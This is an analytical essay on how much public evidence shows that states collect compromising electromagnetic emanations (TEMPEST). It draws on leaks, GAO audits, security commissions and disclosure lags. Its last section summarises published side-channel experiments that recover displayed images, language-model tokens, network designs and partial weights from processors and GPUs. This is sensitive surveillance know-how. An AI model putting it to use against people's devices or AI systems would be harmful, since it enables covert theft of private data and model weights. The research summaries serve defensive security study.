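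Later disclosures have added little on emanations. The Shadow Brokers released software. In December 2025 an analyst writing as Libroot was still finding overlooked details in Snowden's documents, but these were about compromised telephone and satellite companies. No leak up to 2026 appears to have revealed a newer equivalent of the list or the catalogue.

Nearly everything in these leaks is about American tools, with Britain as a partner on PHOTOANGLO. No comparable Russian or Chinese catalogue is public. This imbalance reflects who leaked and is not evidence of which states have such equipment. Even someone who found a foreign device might not be able to identify its owner. NSA built LOUDAUTO and TAWDRYYARD entirely from commercial parts so that nobody could trace them to the agency, and other services can buy the same parts.

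## What official threat assessments and security spending show

The leaks reveal almost nothing about collection by America's rivals, so many people look instead at how the likely targets protect themselves. They argue that American officials, who have seen secret evidence about foreign spies, would not have spent heavily on protection against emanations unless somebody was listening. Libarynth's *All you Ever Wanted to Know About TEMPEST*, an unsigned web guide, takes heavy spending as a sign that the threat is real.

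Even if officials spend rationally, outsiders cannot infer from the spending alone how likely officials think an attack is, because the sensible amount also depends on the size of the possible loss. A countermeasure that completely prevents a loss is worth buying if it costs less per year than p × L, where p is the yearly chance of the loss and L is the damage it would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency spends $50 million a year. It may think it has a 50 percent chance of losing $100 million that year, or a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion. The expected loss is $50 million in both cases. Losing war plans or cipher keys would do enormous damage, so officials could rationally spend heavily to protect them even if hardly anybody expected an attack.

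The argument also holds only if buyers of the protection had seen and weighed the evidence. American reviewers examined this several times between 1985 and 1994 and found that buyers often had not.

### What the auditors found in 1986

GAO's auditors visited 23 military offices and installations and 23 contractors to check whether the Defense Department followed national policy on emanations. They did not examine whether any foreign service was collecting emanations.

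*Background on TEMPEST*, the Congressional Research Service memorandum, lists four kinds of protection that American agencies have used (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026): keeping outsiders at a distance, putting metal around the machine or the room, running many machines at once so that their signals mask one another, and filtering the signals. The Air Force told GAO that protection added about 25 percent to the price of equipment, while industry sources said it could more than double the price. Because the Defense Department had no separate budget line for protection, GAO could only repeat an estimate that total spending was hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

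The estimate came from *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), a report by the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices. The Secretary of Defense had set up this panel, known as the Stilwell Commission after its chairman, the retired general Richard Stilwell, following the arrests of four current and former Navy members for espionage. The panel did not explain how it reached the figure and called its own review of resources cursory. Gabrielson's course slides, *TEMPEST Low Emission Controlled Design* (2002), also quote the figure. Several sources therefore give the number, but it rests on one unexplained sentence in the commission's report.

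The figure is believable as an order of magnitude. If it is right, the government spent dozens of times as much on protection as on research into emanations. Boak had put that research spending at three to five million dollars a year around 1981.

Officials bought much of the protective equipment without checking whether they needed it. In January 1984 the government issued NACSI 5004, a set of procedures, classified Secret, for deciding what protection a site needed. GAO found that officers at four Air Force locations still required specially approved equipment for all classified processing without evaluating the need. Of ten Air Force TEMPEST officers the auditors visited, two had no copy of the procedures more than a year after they came out, and four of the other eight were still following older, stricter guidance. One Army officer, who thought the procedures an "excellent money-saving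 document", reported that another command had tried to keep field units from learning about them. Army officials said they considered the document too general for use in the field.

When an evaluation was done, costs could fall sharply. One contractor dropped plans for two shielded enclosures and saved about $800,000. Another objected to building an enclosure that would have cost $500,000 or more, and a specialist decided that measures costing about $90,000 would be enough.

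The auditors also found the opposite problem, too little oversight of contractors. An Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems had found that most were processing classified information without the required inspection. One Navy command considered countermeasures necessary for certain work the Navy did itself, but asked for none when a nearby contractor did similar work. The command's programme office assumed that the Defense Investigative Service would set the requirements, but that service told GAO that most of its inspectors lacked the expertise even to check them.

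Spending of this kind is not good evidence of a foreign threat. Most of those systems went unchecked, which is unlikely if officials were convinced that spies were listening, yet some officials bought shielding for everything, which is unlikely if they were convinced that no one was. A unit's spending seems to have depended on which rulebook it had and who it thought was responsible for the decision. Contractors also had less reason to object to the costs because they could pass them back to the government through their overheads.

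But GAO did not examine overseas sites or the most tightly restricted intelligence material, which are presumably the targets a foreign intelligence service would most like to attack. Its findings of waste apply to ordinary classified work inside the United States.

NSA told GAO that the report contained "extremely sensitive" information but declined to classify it. GAO published it, reasoning that the same facts were in readily available sources. In February 1990, the Defense Department responded with a classified directive that required evaluations before purchases above a certain price. GAO then closed its recommendations, noting that nobody could estimate the savings. Wyden (2026) has asked GAO to review the matter again.

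### Officials who knew the evidence and cut back

The decisions of the few people with access to the intelligence are more informative than those of thousands of buyers. According to Gabrielson, an engineer who worked in the field, the American programme was based for its first 25 years on the existence of a vulnerability, and threat data were "scarce". By 1983 costs were rising and more real data were emerging. Stilwell, then a senior Pentagon official, asked specialists to review the policy because the threat inside the United States appeared minimal.

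In a 1984 Department of Defense memorandum, *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry*, Stilwell complained to the armed services that the TEMPEST protection they demanded from contractors often went far beyond national policy. He ruled out such protection for Confidential information, the lowest classification level, and allowed it for Secret information only if there was a "clear and compelling requirement".

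The Stilwell Commission repeated the complaint a year later, so the two documents are not independent. Contractors told the commission that military buyers were still insisting on shielded equipment despite the change of policy. The commissioners thought that if buyers followed the new policy, the savings would pay for a large part of the commission's other proposals. They accepted that protection might be essential in some places overseas, but called the environment in the United States "dramatically different". The report was unanimous, and the commissioners included William Odom, the director of NSA.

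In 1991 the CIA's inspector general called for a review of domestic requirements based on the actual threat. The public knows of this from a short passage in the Joint Security Commission's *Redefining Security* (February 1994). The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence had asked the commission for a simpler and cheaper security system. The commission wrote that past decisions had frequently assumed "an all-knowing, highly competent enemy".

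In the fifth chapter, *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, the commissioners wrote that the outcome in 1991 suggested the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars protecting against a vulnerability with "a very low probability of exploitation". They did not make clear whether this conclusion came from the inspector general or from the review he had called for, and they gave no figure for the probability.

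Their favourite example was an aerospace company's renovation of a building for two highly secret American programmes. Each programme wanted protection against emanations, and the cost rose from $1.5 million to $3 million just so that neither could detect the other's signals.

In Recommendation 47, the commissioners advised that "domestic TEMPEST countermeasures not be employed except in response to specific threat data ..."

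Agencies that already waived protection inside the United States argued that a foreign government would be unlikely to risk an operation in a place it did not control. Such an attack also takes expertise, closeness to the target and a lot of time. Other agencies wanted to keep the protection because they thought it discouraged attempts and expected better technology to make the problem worse. The commission recorded these objections but hardly answered them. The argument about technology deserved an answer, since a building may last for decades after officials decide not to shield it.

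The chapter also shows signs of haste. The commissioners call the domestic threat "minimal", but two paragraphs later they refer to "the absence of a domestic threat", which is a stronger claim. They also mistake TEMPEST for an acronym, an error also found in the 1993 draft legal paper, so a specialist may never have checked the text.

Even so, their judgement deserves weight. The members included Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of NSA, and Richard Stolz, who had run the CIA's clandestine service. Officials who relax a rule risk blame if a spy then gets through, but they seldom lose their careers for wasting money on security. A decision to relax a rule is therefore better evidence of what officials believe than a decision to keep spending. Budgets were shrinking in 1994, which makes that year's advice weaker evidence, but Stilwell had made his cuts in 1984, when the Cold War was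 tense and American defence spending was rising.

### Threat by place, and a list of countries

Three months before the commission reported, the National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee issued *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), an instruction to all federal agencies known as NSTISSI 7000. NSA released a heavily redacted copy after John Young appealed.

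The instruction sorts places outside the United States into high, medium and low threat. NSA blacked out nearly all of the definitions, but some of the resulting review requirements are legible. In a high-threat place, a specialist must review every facility that handles national security information, even if the information is unclassified. In a low-threat place, facilities that process Top Secret information need a review. Those that process only Secret information need one in certain cases, such as when they are within 200 metres of something belonging to a country on a threat list. The words identifying that "something" are missing, but reviewers are instructed in an annex to consider how near a site is to such countries' "establishments", so it probably means embassies and similar premises.

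A review does not oblige anyone to buy equipment. The specialist recommends the cheapest measure that will keep the signals inside what the instruction calls the "inspectable space". This is the area around the equipment where an attack is impractical, or where the government has the legal authority to find and remove an attacker. That definition explains much of the difference between home and abroad, because American police can search a suspicious van in Virginia but not one parked outside the embassy in Moscow.

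The ratings were in Annex A, and NSA withheld seven pages of it. The annex was supposed to be an annual assessment, but the March 1995 version replaced one dated June 1991 and updated that September. For more than three years, the specialists had been working from an assessment that predated the collapse of the Soviet Union.

The released text's most direct evidence of foreign attacks is a memorandum of 19 September 1995. NSTISSI 7000 had at first relied on the FBI's National Security Threat List, which was not based on whether a country could collect emanations. The advisory group in charge of the policy wanted a list based on ability and motivation, so NSA's threat office compiled one of countries that had "demonstrated hostile intentions toward U.S. interests" and were "known to exploit compromising emanations".

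The writers addressed this to colleagues who had to apply the list, and they did not expect outsiders to read it. But they had some interest in portraying the threat as real, because a commission had recently recommended abandoning most of their work inside the United States.

The list itself, Annex C, makes a weaker claim than the memorandum. Its legible heading refers to countries that "have the capabilities to use TEMPEST" in some way against the American government. A note at the bottom, marked with an asterisk, reads "Known to have", followed by a blacked-out word, "TEMPEST", another blacked-out passage and "against U.S. interests". The public can't see which countries have the asterisk, but if only some do, NSA was separating those it knew had done it from those that merely could, and the memorandum overstated what was known about the rest.

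NSA had covered the names with crayon, but Cryptome found that photocopying the page lightened the crayon enough to reveal some of the darker type. Its transcription lists China, France, Germany, Hungary, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and Taiwan. It also lists Bulgaria, Cuba, the Czech Republic, Norway, Poland and Slovakia, each with a question mark. Other entries remain illegible. Cryptome invited readers to send corrections, anonymously if they preferred.

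These readings should carry little weight. Somebody who can make out only a word's length and a few strokes will tend to fill in a plausible country, and there is no clean copy to check the result against. The transcription is probably incomplete, because Russia is not among the readings although Soviet attacks on American embassies are the best documented. The Netherlands and Norway are NATO allies and hardly fit a list of countries with hostile intentions, so either those names are misreadings or the annex covers any country with the ability, whatever its intentions.

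Even a perfect reading would establish only what NSA thought of these countries in 1995. The memorandum's general statement is more reliable than any of the names. In it, NSA told other agencies that it knew of foreign states exploiting emanations, but the released text does not include what those states had obtained.

### A low threat at home and a higher one abroad

The Joint Security Commission and NSTISSI 7000 contradict each other less than they seem to. The commission was concerned mainly with the United States, while most of the legible detail in NSTISSI 7000 is about places abroad. The commission also recognised "the need for an active overseas TEMPEST program".

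The known cases also fit this division. The Soviet Union attacked the American embassy in Moscow, Wright described operations against embassies in London, and every named target on the NSA's 2010 list was in Washington or New York. In each case the collectors worked in their own country, where they could use a neighbouring building, send in their own workmen and stay without fear of arrest.

A Senate report on the US embassy in Moscow, attached to the CIA's *SSCI Hearings on Counterintelligence and Security Issues* (1988), describes how great this advantage could be. The Americans built their new embassy partly from precast concrete that Soviet workers had made off site without American supervision. In 1985 the Senate Intelligence Committee heard strong evidence that the Soviets had built a surveillance system into the structure. For their own embassy in Washington, the Soviets used only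 concrete poured on site and inspected the materials. The report covers implants and bugs rather than passive collection, so it gives only general support for the claim that the threat is higher abroad.

The report also describes a case in which spending clearly followed a threat. After the bugged typewriters were discovered in 1984, Congress provided $35 million for security at missions overseas, and the State Department used part of it to buy, ship and repair typewriters more securely. But the spending adds no evidence of the threat beyond the typewriters themselves.

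Some sites can be exposed even when the average threat at home is low, such as buildings close to a foreign embassy, since an embassy can hold a listening post of the kind Frost described. That presumably explains the 200-metre rule in low-threat countries. A similar rule may have applied inside the United States. The changes issued with the 1995 list include one to the domestic requirements, in a passage that had evidently referred to the FBI's threat list. The domestic requirements are blacked out, so any distance they set is unknown.

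### Rules still in force

In its June 2026 security checklist, which ATO Pathways reproduces, the Defense Department still tells inspectors to consider emanations at all locations outside the continental United States but only at "select" locations inside it. The checklist is based on a 2004 instruction with the same number and title as the 1993 one.

The substance of the purchasing rules is even older. DFARS's *Protection Against Compromising Emanations* (2019), a standard clause for defence contracts, refers to the 1992 test manual, TEMPEST/1-92, or to another standard named in the contract. The clause was still in the November 2025 edition. Under a companion rule, *Compromising emanations*, the office that wants the equipment decides what protection to specify, so the choice rests with the same kind of local official whose habits GAO criticised in 1986.

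Rules like these can easily stay in force after the evidence no longer supports them. Withdrawing one takes effort and exposes somebody to blame, and contractors cannot challenge threat assessments they are not allowed to read. The rules might also have lasted because new intelligence keeps confirming the threat, and an outsider cannot tell from the rules alone which explanation is right.

NATO and China have their own standards. NATO's, SDIP-27, has three levels of protection, roughly for an attacker in the next room, 20 metres away or 100 metres away. China's state secrets administration has issued standards including BMB5-2000, a 2000 standard for places that use equipment handling classified information. At least the American and NATO standards are not independent evidence of the threat, because NATO's levels correspond closely to the American ones and the United States is NATO's largest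 member.

The rules are good evidence that governments have measured the emanations from their own equipment and believe a capable enemy could read them, but much weaker evidence that an enemy has done so. Boak admitted that the NSA staff who protected American communications estimated foreign collectors' abilities largely from those of America's own collectors. If Chinese officials reason the same way, their standards reflect what China's collectors can do more than what foreign collectors have done to China.

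## What the lack of known recent cases shows

The most recent emanation operations in the public record appear on the NSA's list of September 2010. Some specialists take the lack of later cases as a sign that the method matters little in practice. ESET (2021), a security company, advised owners of isolated networks to block the malware that real attackers use before worrying about data leaking out as radio, sound or light, because no publicly disclosed attack had extracted data that way.

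This is partly an argument from silence, which treats the absence of a report as evidence that something did not happen. It works only if people would probably have heard about the event. The lack of an earthquake report in a city's newspaper is excellent evidence that the city had no earthquake, but the lack of a burglary report is almost no evidence against a burglary that the victim would not have noticed.

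### When silence counts as evidence

Historians mostly meet this problem in ancient texts. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018), applies a method devised by the philosopher Timothy McGrew. It multiplies the probabilities that a writer would have noticed the event, that he would have recorded it if he noticed, and that the record would have survived and reached modern historians. The product is roughly the chance that we would know about the event. If each probability is 90 percent, the product is 73 percent, and silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50 to 79 percent. If each is 67 percent, silence raises it to less than 60 percent.

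The same calculation works for spying. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that a state is using a certain capability, and let d be the chance that its use would have become public in the period. If nobody invents false cases, the probability after a silent period is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p is 50 percent. If d is 5 percent, the result is 0.475 ÷ 0.975, or about 49 percent, so the lack of known cases tells us almost nothing. If d is 60 percent, the result is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 percent, which is a substantial drop.

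The value of d depends partly on how often the state uses the capability. If each operation independently has a 1 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one does is 5 percent for five operations (1 − 0.99⁵) and 60 percent for 91. The lack of known cases is therefore fair evidence against use at dozens of sites but hardly any evidence against use at a handful. The number of operations matters less than in this example because real disclosures are not independent. One leaker can expose fifty operations at once, as happened with the 2010 list.

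The formula never gives a result higher than p, whatever the value of d. The lack of known cases is therefore not evidence that the spying happens, though people sometimes suggest it shows how well the spies hide. Good hiding would only explain why the lack of cases is weak evidence against the spying.

All these figures are invented, and there is no good way to measure the real ones. John Lange, whose 1966 article Milstead discusses, pointed out that a historical event may be the only one of its type, which leaves historians relying on hunches. Known cases can at least inform those hunches, because they show how targets noticed an operation and what they did next.

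### Noticing and telling

A passive collector may be visible without revealing what he is doing. In a 1970s revision of his lectures, Boak described a Soviet spy trawler that had loitered off Guam for many months. The Americans could see the ship, but Boak did not know whether it was only recording unenciphered radio traffic or also exploiting compromising emanations.

Hidden hardware is only slightly easier to find. Boak told his students that a government committee formed around 1956 soon counted nearly 600 microphones found in American buildings overseas, about 90 percent of them behind the Iron Curtain. Every June the committee admitted that techniques for hiding such devices were ahead of its ability to find them. Searchers later found hardware that a dozen earlier inspections had missed.

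American officials made a damaging mistake when they assumed that the Soviets were using only the eavesdropping methods already discovered at the U.S. embassy in Moscow. Until 1984, according to Maneki, the United States believed that the Soviets eavesdropped on the embassy only with bugs that picked up sound in rooms. But the first bugged typewriter had been shipped there in October 1976. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in the embassy chimney, and the intelligence agencies never worked out what it was for. A technician examined the typewriters that year but x-rayed only the motor and the parts that supplied its power. He assumed that a bug would have altered those parts, but the bugs then in place ran on batteries.

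The Soviets could also switch the bugs off by remote control when inspectors were nearby, and they hid the transmissions among television signals. NSA searched for the bugs only because an allied country had found one in equipment at its own embassy. The Crypto Museum dates that discovery to January 1983, and Maneki writes that NSA learned of it in August. Her official history, published 29 years later, does not name the ally.

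Few figures exist on how often targets notice and report an attack. The best available concern computer intrusion and appear in *Security in Cyberspace* (1996), a statement by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Testers from a Defense Department agency broke into 18,200 of the department's systems. The people running those systems noticed 910 of the break-ins (5 percent) and reported 246 of these to a superior. About 1.4 percent of the successful attacks therefore led to even an internal report.

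Network monitoring has improved greatly since 1996, so that percentage is not a reliable guide to computer intrusion today. But better monitoring does not help detect passive collection, which leaves nothing in a machine's logs.

Companies that notice an attack have reasons to keep quiet. The Senate staff cited a survey in which 83 percent of respondents said they would not tell the police about an intrusion, and over 70 percent gave fear of bad publicity as their main reason. Fewer than a tenth of those who received the questionnaire answered it, so the percentages are rough. But the fear was reasonable, because after the press reported a computer theft from Citibank, six competitors immediately tried to win its twenty largest customers. A company that found a strange antenna aimed at its offices would face a similar risk.

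Madsen and Yousefi, who built a probabilistic model of why people fail to deny unflattering claims, suggest that silence often reflects a conflict between a source's motives. A government that finds a listening device may want to warn its allies and embarrass the culprit. But announcing the discovery would tell the culprit which devices to replace, and would end any chance of watching who collects them or feeding false information through them.

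In the Japanese case of 1962, counter-intelligence officers tried to watch the carport overnight, but the antenna disappeared. In 1984 NSA hid its search of the Moscow equipment from the Soviets and from most of the embassy's staff, who thought the equipment was being upgraded. After the discovery, NSA briefed its senior officials one at a time in a soundproof chamber.

### How long disclosure took

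The table gives the delay for nine cases that did become public. Where nobody knows when an operation began, the count starts from the year the target found the device or from the date of the earliest document, so the true delay is longer. The table omits the Moscow microwave beam because its purpose is still disputed.

| Case | Start of count | Public | Lag in years | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
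| Leak from the 131-B2 mixer | 1943 | 2007 | 64 | Official release |
| Great Seal bug | 1945 | 1960 | 15 | Discovery by the target, then an announcement |
| ENGULF | 1956 | 1987 | 31 | Memoir |
| STOCKADE | 1960 | 1987 | 27 | Memoir |
| Antenna in Japan | 1962 (found) | 2007 | 45 | Discovery by the target, then official release |
| Metal grid in the Moscow embassy | 1964 (found) | 2007 | 43 | Discovery by the target, then official release |
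| GUNMAN typewriters | 1976 | 1985 | 9 | Discovery by the target, then a leak |
| DROPMIRE | 2007 (document) | 2013 | 6 | Leak |
| CTX4000 and RAGEMASTER | 2008 (document) | 2013 | 5 | Leak |

The 131-B2 entry records a discovery about an American machine rather than a spying operation, but it shows how long a government can keep a basic fact about the subject secret. Joel McNamara, who for years maintained a leading public collection of information on TEMPEST, told *Wired*, in a story reposted by Information Security News, that the 1943 date was roughly ten years earlier than he had expected. By NSA's account, the government itself apparently forgot the problem after the war until 1951, when the CIA, experimenting with the same model of mixer, read messages a quarter of a mile down the line.

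Targets that discovered an operation did not always publicise it quickly. The Americans found the Great Seal bug in 1952 but did not display it at the United Nations until 1960, weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane. In 1964 they publicised the microphones in their Moscow embassy but not the metal grid, which might have concerned emanations. The public learned about the grid 43 years later, so anyone following the news in 1964 would have thought the whole case was public.

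Even a leak that comes quickly can understate the scale of an operation. CBS Evening News' *Electronic Spy Operation* (1985) reported that the Soviets had bugged about a dozen embassy typewriters for "at least one year, and probably longer". NSA had found sixteen, including those in Leningrad, and the oldest had been in use for nearly eight years.

The average and median lags in the table are both 27 years. Both figures understate the true delay, because the table cannot include operations that are still secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state began ten operations in 2010 and that three became public after 3, 5 and 10 years. The average for the known cases is 6 years. But the other seven have already stayed secret for 16 years, so the true average for all ten is at least (18 + 7 × 16) ÷ 10, or 13 years. This minimum will keep rising until all ten are public, and some operations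 never become public.

The same bias makes disclosure seem to be getting faster. The three most recent cases in the table have the shortest lags, but an operation that began in 2008 can appear in a table drawn up in 2026 only if it was disclosed within 18 years. If its lag is 40 years, it won't become public until 2048.

NSA's list is dated 2010, sixteen years ago. Only four of the nine cases became public within sixteen years, and that count leaves out any operations that are still secret. The two shortest lags also depended on people who took documents from inside the American system or its allies. Without a similar leak about the years since 2010, an observer in 2026 should expect to know of few or no operations from that period, even if states were running many.

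### Easier ways to get the same information

The strongest reason to believe that states seldom collect emanations is that ordinary hacking is usually easier, a point the Congressional Research Service (CRS) made in the memorandum released by Senator Wyden's office. This reason does not depend on the lack of known recent cases. A hacker gets the data itself, often from another continent, while someone collecting emanations may get only what was on one screen. CRS also noted that people now carry their devices around while a planted sensor stays where it is, which makes the sensor less worthwhile.

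ESET's study supports this argument even for isolated networks, which have no physical connection to any other network. The company compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to spy on such networks and attributed them all to highly capable, persistent groups of the kind that usually work for states. These groups had more reason than most to try radio or sound, because they could not log in from abroad. Yet all 17 sets moved data on USB drives. In some cases, somebody apparently had to carry the drive in and out on purpose.

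This is good evidence about malware, but it covers only part of the subject. ESET counted software that sets up a hidden channel out of an isolated machine, so a spy who records the natural emanations of an uninfected machine would not be counted. ESET also acknowledged that security companies discover new threats through reports their products send back, and that isolated machines send none, which creates "a significant blind spot". It knew about three of the 17 only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents, and had never seen samples of them.

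People who protect isolated systems reply with Boak's prediction that attackers will turn to emanations once defenders close the easier routes. The reply is sound in principle, but isolation by itself closes only one route, as the USB drives show. Before emanations become the attacker's best remaining option, the defender also has to control removable media, check deliveries of equipment, and make staff hard to recruit. The few organisations that manage all of this are probably guarding something valuable, so a low rate of use across all targets is weak evidence about the danger to them.

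The substitution argument also assumes that a spy chooses one method and drops the others, but on NSA's own list, most of the offices where it collected emanations also had its implants. Once a service has a team and a listening post near an embassy, adding a second method may require few extra resources.

The existence of easier alternatives is a reason to start with a lower p. If someone therefore gives a state only a 10 percent chance of using emanations against a certain type of target, and d is 5 percent, the lack of known cases lowers the estimate to about 9.5 percent. Nearly all the drop from 50 percent comes from the argument about alternatives. The American commissioners who judged the domestic threat minimal in 1994 reasoned similarly about cost and risk, so people can test that judgement by asking whether the costs and risks have changed.

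### Who gets caught, and whose secrets come out

The cases that become public are not a fair sample of those that occur. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote in 1996 that most documented computer intrusions with an identified culprit involved "the least competent attacker". One investigator told them, "we are only catching the bottom of the food chain". The staff wrote that a state would probably be more sophisticated and harder to defend against.

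Something similar probably happens with emanations, although discovery there also depends partly on the method used. In every case in the table that a target discovered for itself, it found a physical object, such as a carved seal, an antenna, a grid or a typewriter part. No target found a purely passive operation run from a building across the street. The public record therefore overrepresents implants relative to passive listening, and careless services relative to careful ones.

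This bias has limits. The GUNMAN bugs were among the most advanced devices NSA's engineers had seen, and NSA still found them once it knew to look. The groups in ESET's study were also skilled, and they were exposed too, though several had worked for years by then. Skill delays discovery and makes it less likely, but does not rule it out. No evidence could disprove the claim that the best services are never caught.

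Coverage by country is even more uneven. The Soviet Union was the collector in three of the nine cases, Britain in two and the United States in two. Nobody has publicly identified who put up the antenna in Japan. The American and British cases became public because insiders wrote or leaked something, and the Soviet cases became public because Americans found the hardware and eventually talked about it.

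The table contains no Chinese case. CRS named no country when it discussed present-day risks, and the clearest official hint is Cryptome's doubtful reading of China's name on a blacked-out American list from 1995. China has no equivalent of the requests and appeals that made the Boak lectures public, and no counterpart to *Spycatcher* or the NSA catalogue has come out of its services. A Chinese operation would therefore most likely become public through a target that noticed it and was willing to say so. For China, d is probably closer to 5 percent than to 60, so the lack of known cases should hardly change anyone's estimate of Chinese collection. That estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as what the physics allows and what Chinese engineers can build.

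## What public experiments and physical limits establish

Universities publish experiments in which engineers recover information from a machine's emanations, and sceptics can buy the same equipment and repeat them. The rest of the record cannot be checked this way, since nobody can rerun ENGULF or inspect a deployed RAGEMASTER. Several of the active research groups are in China, so their papers also give some idea of what Chinese engineers can build, though not of how Chinese intelligence uses it.

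If a published experiment succeeds, an intelligence service with the same access to the target can do at least as much, because it can read the paper, hire similar engineers and buy a better receiver. But the same access is a lot to assume, since experimenters own the machine they attack, choose its software and can sit beside it for as long as they like.

### From a television set to a polling station

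Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company's research laboratories, gave the first widely known public demonstration in 1985. In a project that began in January 1983, he found that an eavesdropper could read a computer screen "very easily using a normal TV receiver". The interference from a screen resembled a television broadcast and lacked only the timing pulses that mark the start of each line and picture. An eavesdropper could supply those pulses from oscillators, adjusting them until the picture stood still.

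Exaggerated claims soon followed, including those of Seline (1991) in a law journal article, *Eavesdropping on the Compromising Emanations of Electronic Equipment*. He put the cost of parts at under $200 and made the same unsupported claim of a one-kilometre range as the draft legal paper of 1993. He added that reading a computer's memory was harder and had to be done from closer. For AI, memory matters more than the screen, because model weights sit in memory and never appear on a screen. Memory traffic also changes constantly, so an eavesdropper can't average out the noise as NIGHTWATCH did with a screen's repeated pictures.

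Newer displays made eavesdropping harder for amateurs. Kuhn wrote in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* that separating a high-resolution screen's readable text from the noise takes special digital receivers, but that by 2006 falling prices had put these within reach of people other than "well-funded spies". In the earlier *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, he pointed out that signal frequencies had risen several orders of magnitude since the first military standards, and that attacks on flat panels and cryptographic chips still worked.

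The method still works today over short distances. *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?* (2026) describes a test of whether someone could spy on Brazilian voters from the next room. With a software-defined radio and a digital television antenna, the researchers recovered images through a masonry wall from less than half a metre away. They concluded that the risk depends strongly on how close the attacker can get. Half a metre and a kilometre can both be accurate ranges for different screens, antennas and surroundings, so a range quoted without those details is nearly useless.

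### Leaks from processors that run AI

Someone spying on an AI system might want the text that passes through it, the design of the network, or the weights. Researchers have made the least progress in recovering the weights.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, tried to recover text from a small open language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it produces a list of 2,048 numbers and multiplies the list by a large table to score all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The electrical activity of that multiplication varies with the numbers. The researchers held a magnetic probe against the circuit board, recorded about 2,400 examples of each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", and trained an image-recognition network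 on the recordings.

The first method correctly identified 97.2 percent of the test examples. A second method estimated the list of numbers, so it could also handle words absent from the training set. It put the right token among its first hundred guesses in 67 percent of cases. The researchers could also recover the gist of the user's prompt from the same numbers. But the probe was almost touching the processor, which they had fixed at one speed. The test examples were also held back from the same collection as the training examples, and a different board would probably be harder to read.

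Recent results on data-centre chips use power readings taken by someone sharing the machine, not signals collected from outside the building. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed block of numbers. While such a model answered harmless public questions on an Nvidia A100, the chip's total power draw revealed the age of the fictional user whose text the model had read earlier. The observer needed an account on the same host computer, access to the user's session, and many repeated requests. Fu and colleagues note that ordinary software can take such readings without administrator rights. *Energon* (2025) used power readings from another data-centre chip, the A40, to tell different language models apart.

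The longest distances come from attempts to learn a neural network's design, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented by Xiao, Feng and colleagues in February 2026, describes one such attack. A graphics processor (GPU) gives off steady radio signals whose strength varies as data moves in and out of its memory, and each type of layer moves data in its own pattern. Using a receiver small enough to fit in a backpack, the team recorded these signals from one metre away on computers with five different consumer GPUs. They labelled the layers of 260 unfamiliar networks with 97.6 percent accuracy, from an average of 0.12 seconds of signal.

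In tests on one of the GPUs, accuracy was above 86 percent at five metres but fell to 42 percent at seven. A concrete wall made little difference, but average accuracy dropped to 70.5 percent when the team trained the system on one generation of chips and tested it on another. Each test also used a single GPU. The largest models run on many at once, and the team left that problem for later. Researchers at NC State also recovered a network's design from a TPU, Google's AI chip, but they had to place a probe on top of the chip and have a second device of the same specification for comparison.

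In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made the best public attempt to recover a neural network's weights from emanations. They guessed a weight, calculated how many bits inside the chip would flip if the guess were right, and checked whether the recorded signal rose and fell with that number over many known inputs. With a probe on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. Choosing the inputs let them isolate one weight at a time.

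They then placed the antenna a metre from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, with a pane of glass in between. This time they assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and looked for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one trial, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. The researchers call the long-range attack "not yet practical" and expect metal shielding would stop it.

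An attacker who doesn't know the neighbours might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, for each of the model's more than one billion weights. Even that estimate assumes that the attacker can hold part of the calculation constant, which is difficult with a language model.

None of these experiments extracted the weights of a whole language model or any weights from a data-centre chip, and none relied on sound. The papers are also not all independent of one another, so they corroborate each other less than their number might imply. Lejla Batina of Radboud University co-wrote both the Raspberry Pi paper and *Kraken*, and the team in China that recovered network designs also produced another of the results below. Researchers choose targets they expect to be able to read and mostly publish what worked, so the figures come from favourable conditions. But small groups did this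 work with equipment that any well-funded laboratory could buy.

### How far ahead states are

Many people assume that intelligence agencies are decades ahead of the public. This is hard to test while an agency's work is secret, but for two discoveries in cryptography, the dates of both the secret and the public work are now known.

Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea and one of the methods in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced the other in 1977. GCHQ was therefore two to six years ahead of public researchers, depending on the result. It did not acknowledge its work until 1997, so anyone who judged its lead by the 27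 years of secrecy would greatly overestimate it.

The other case, differential cryptanalysis, shows a longer lead. This method attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ slightly and studying how the difference spreads. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, but IBM's engineers had known of it by 1974, when they were designing the American Data Encryption Standard (DES), and kept quiet at NSA's request. That is a lead of about 16 years, and NSA may have known even earlier. But the designers seem to have made no special effort to resist linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui used against DES in 1993 and which worked better against DES than differential cryptanalysis did. Either NSA had not discovered linear cryptanalysis by the 1970s, or it chose not to share it with IBM.

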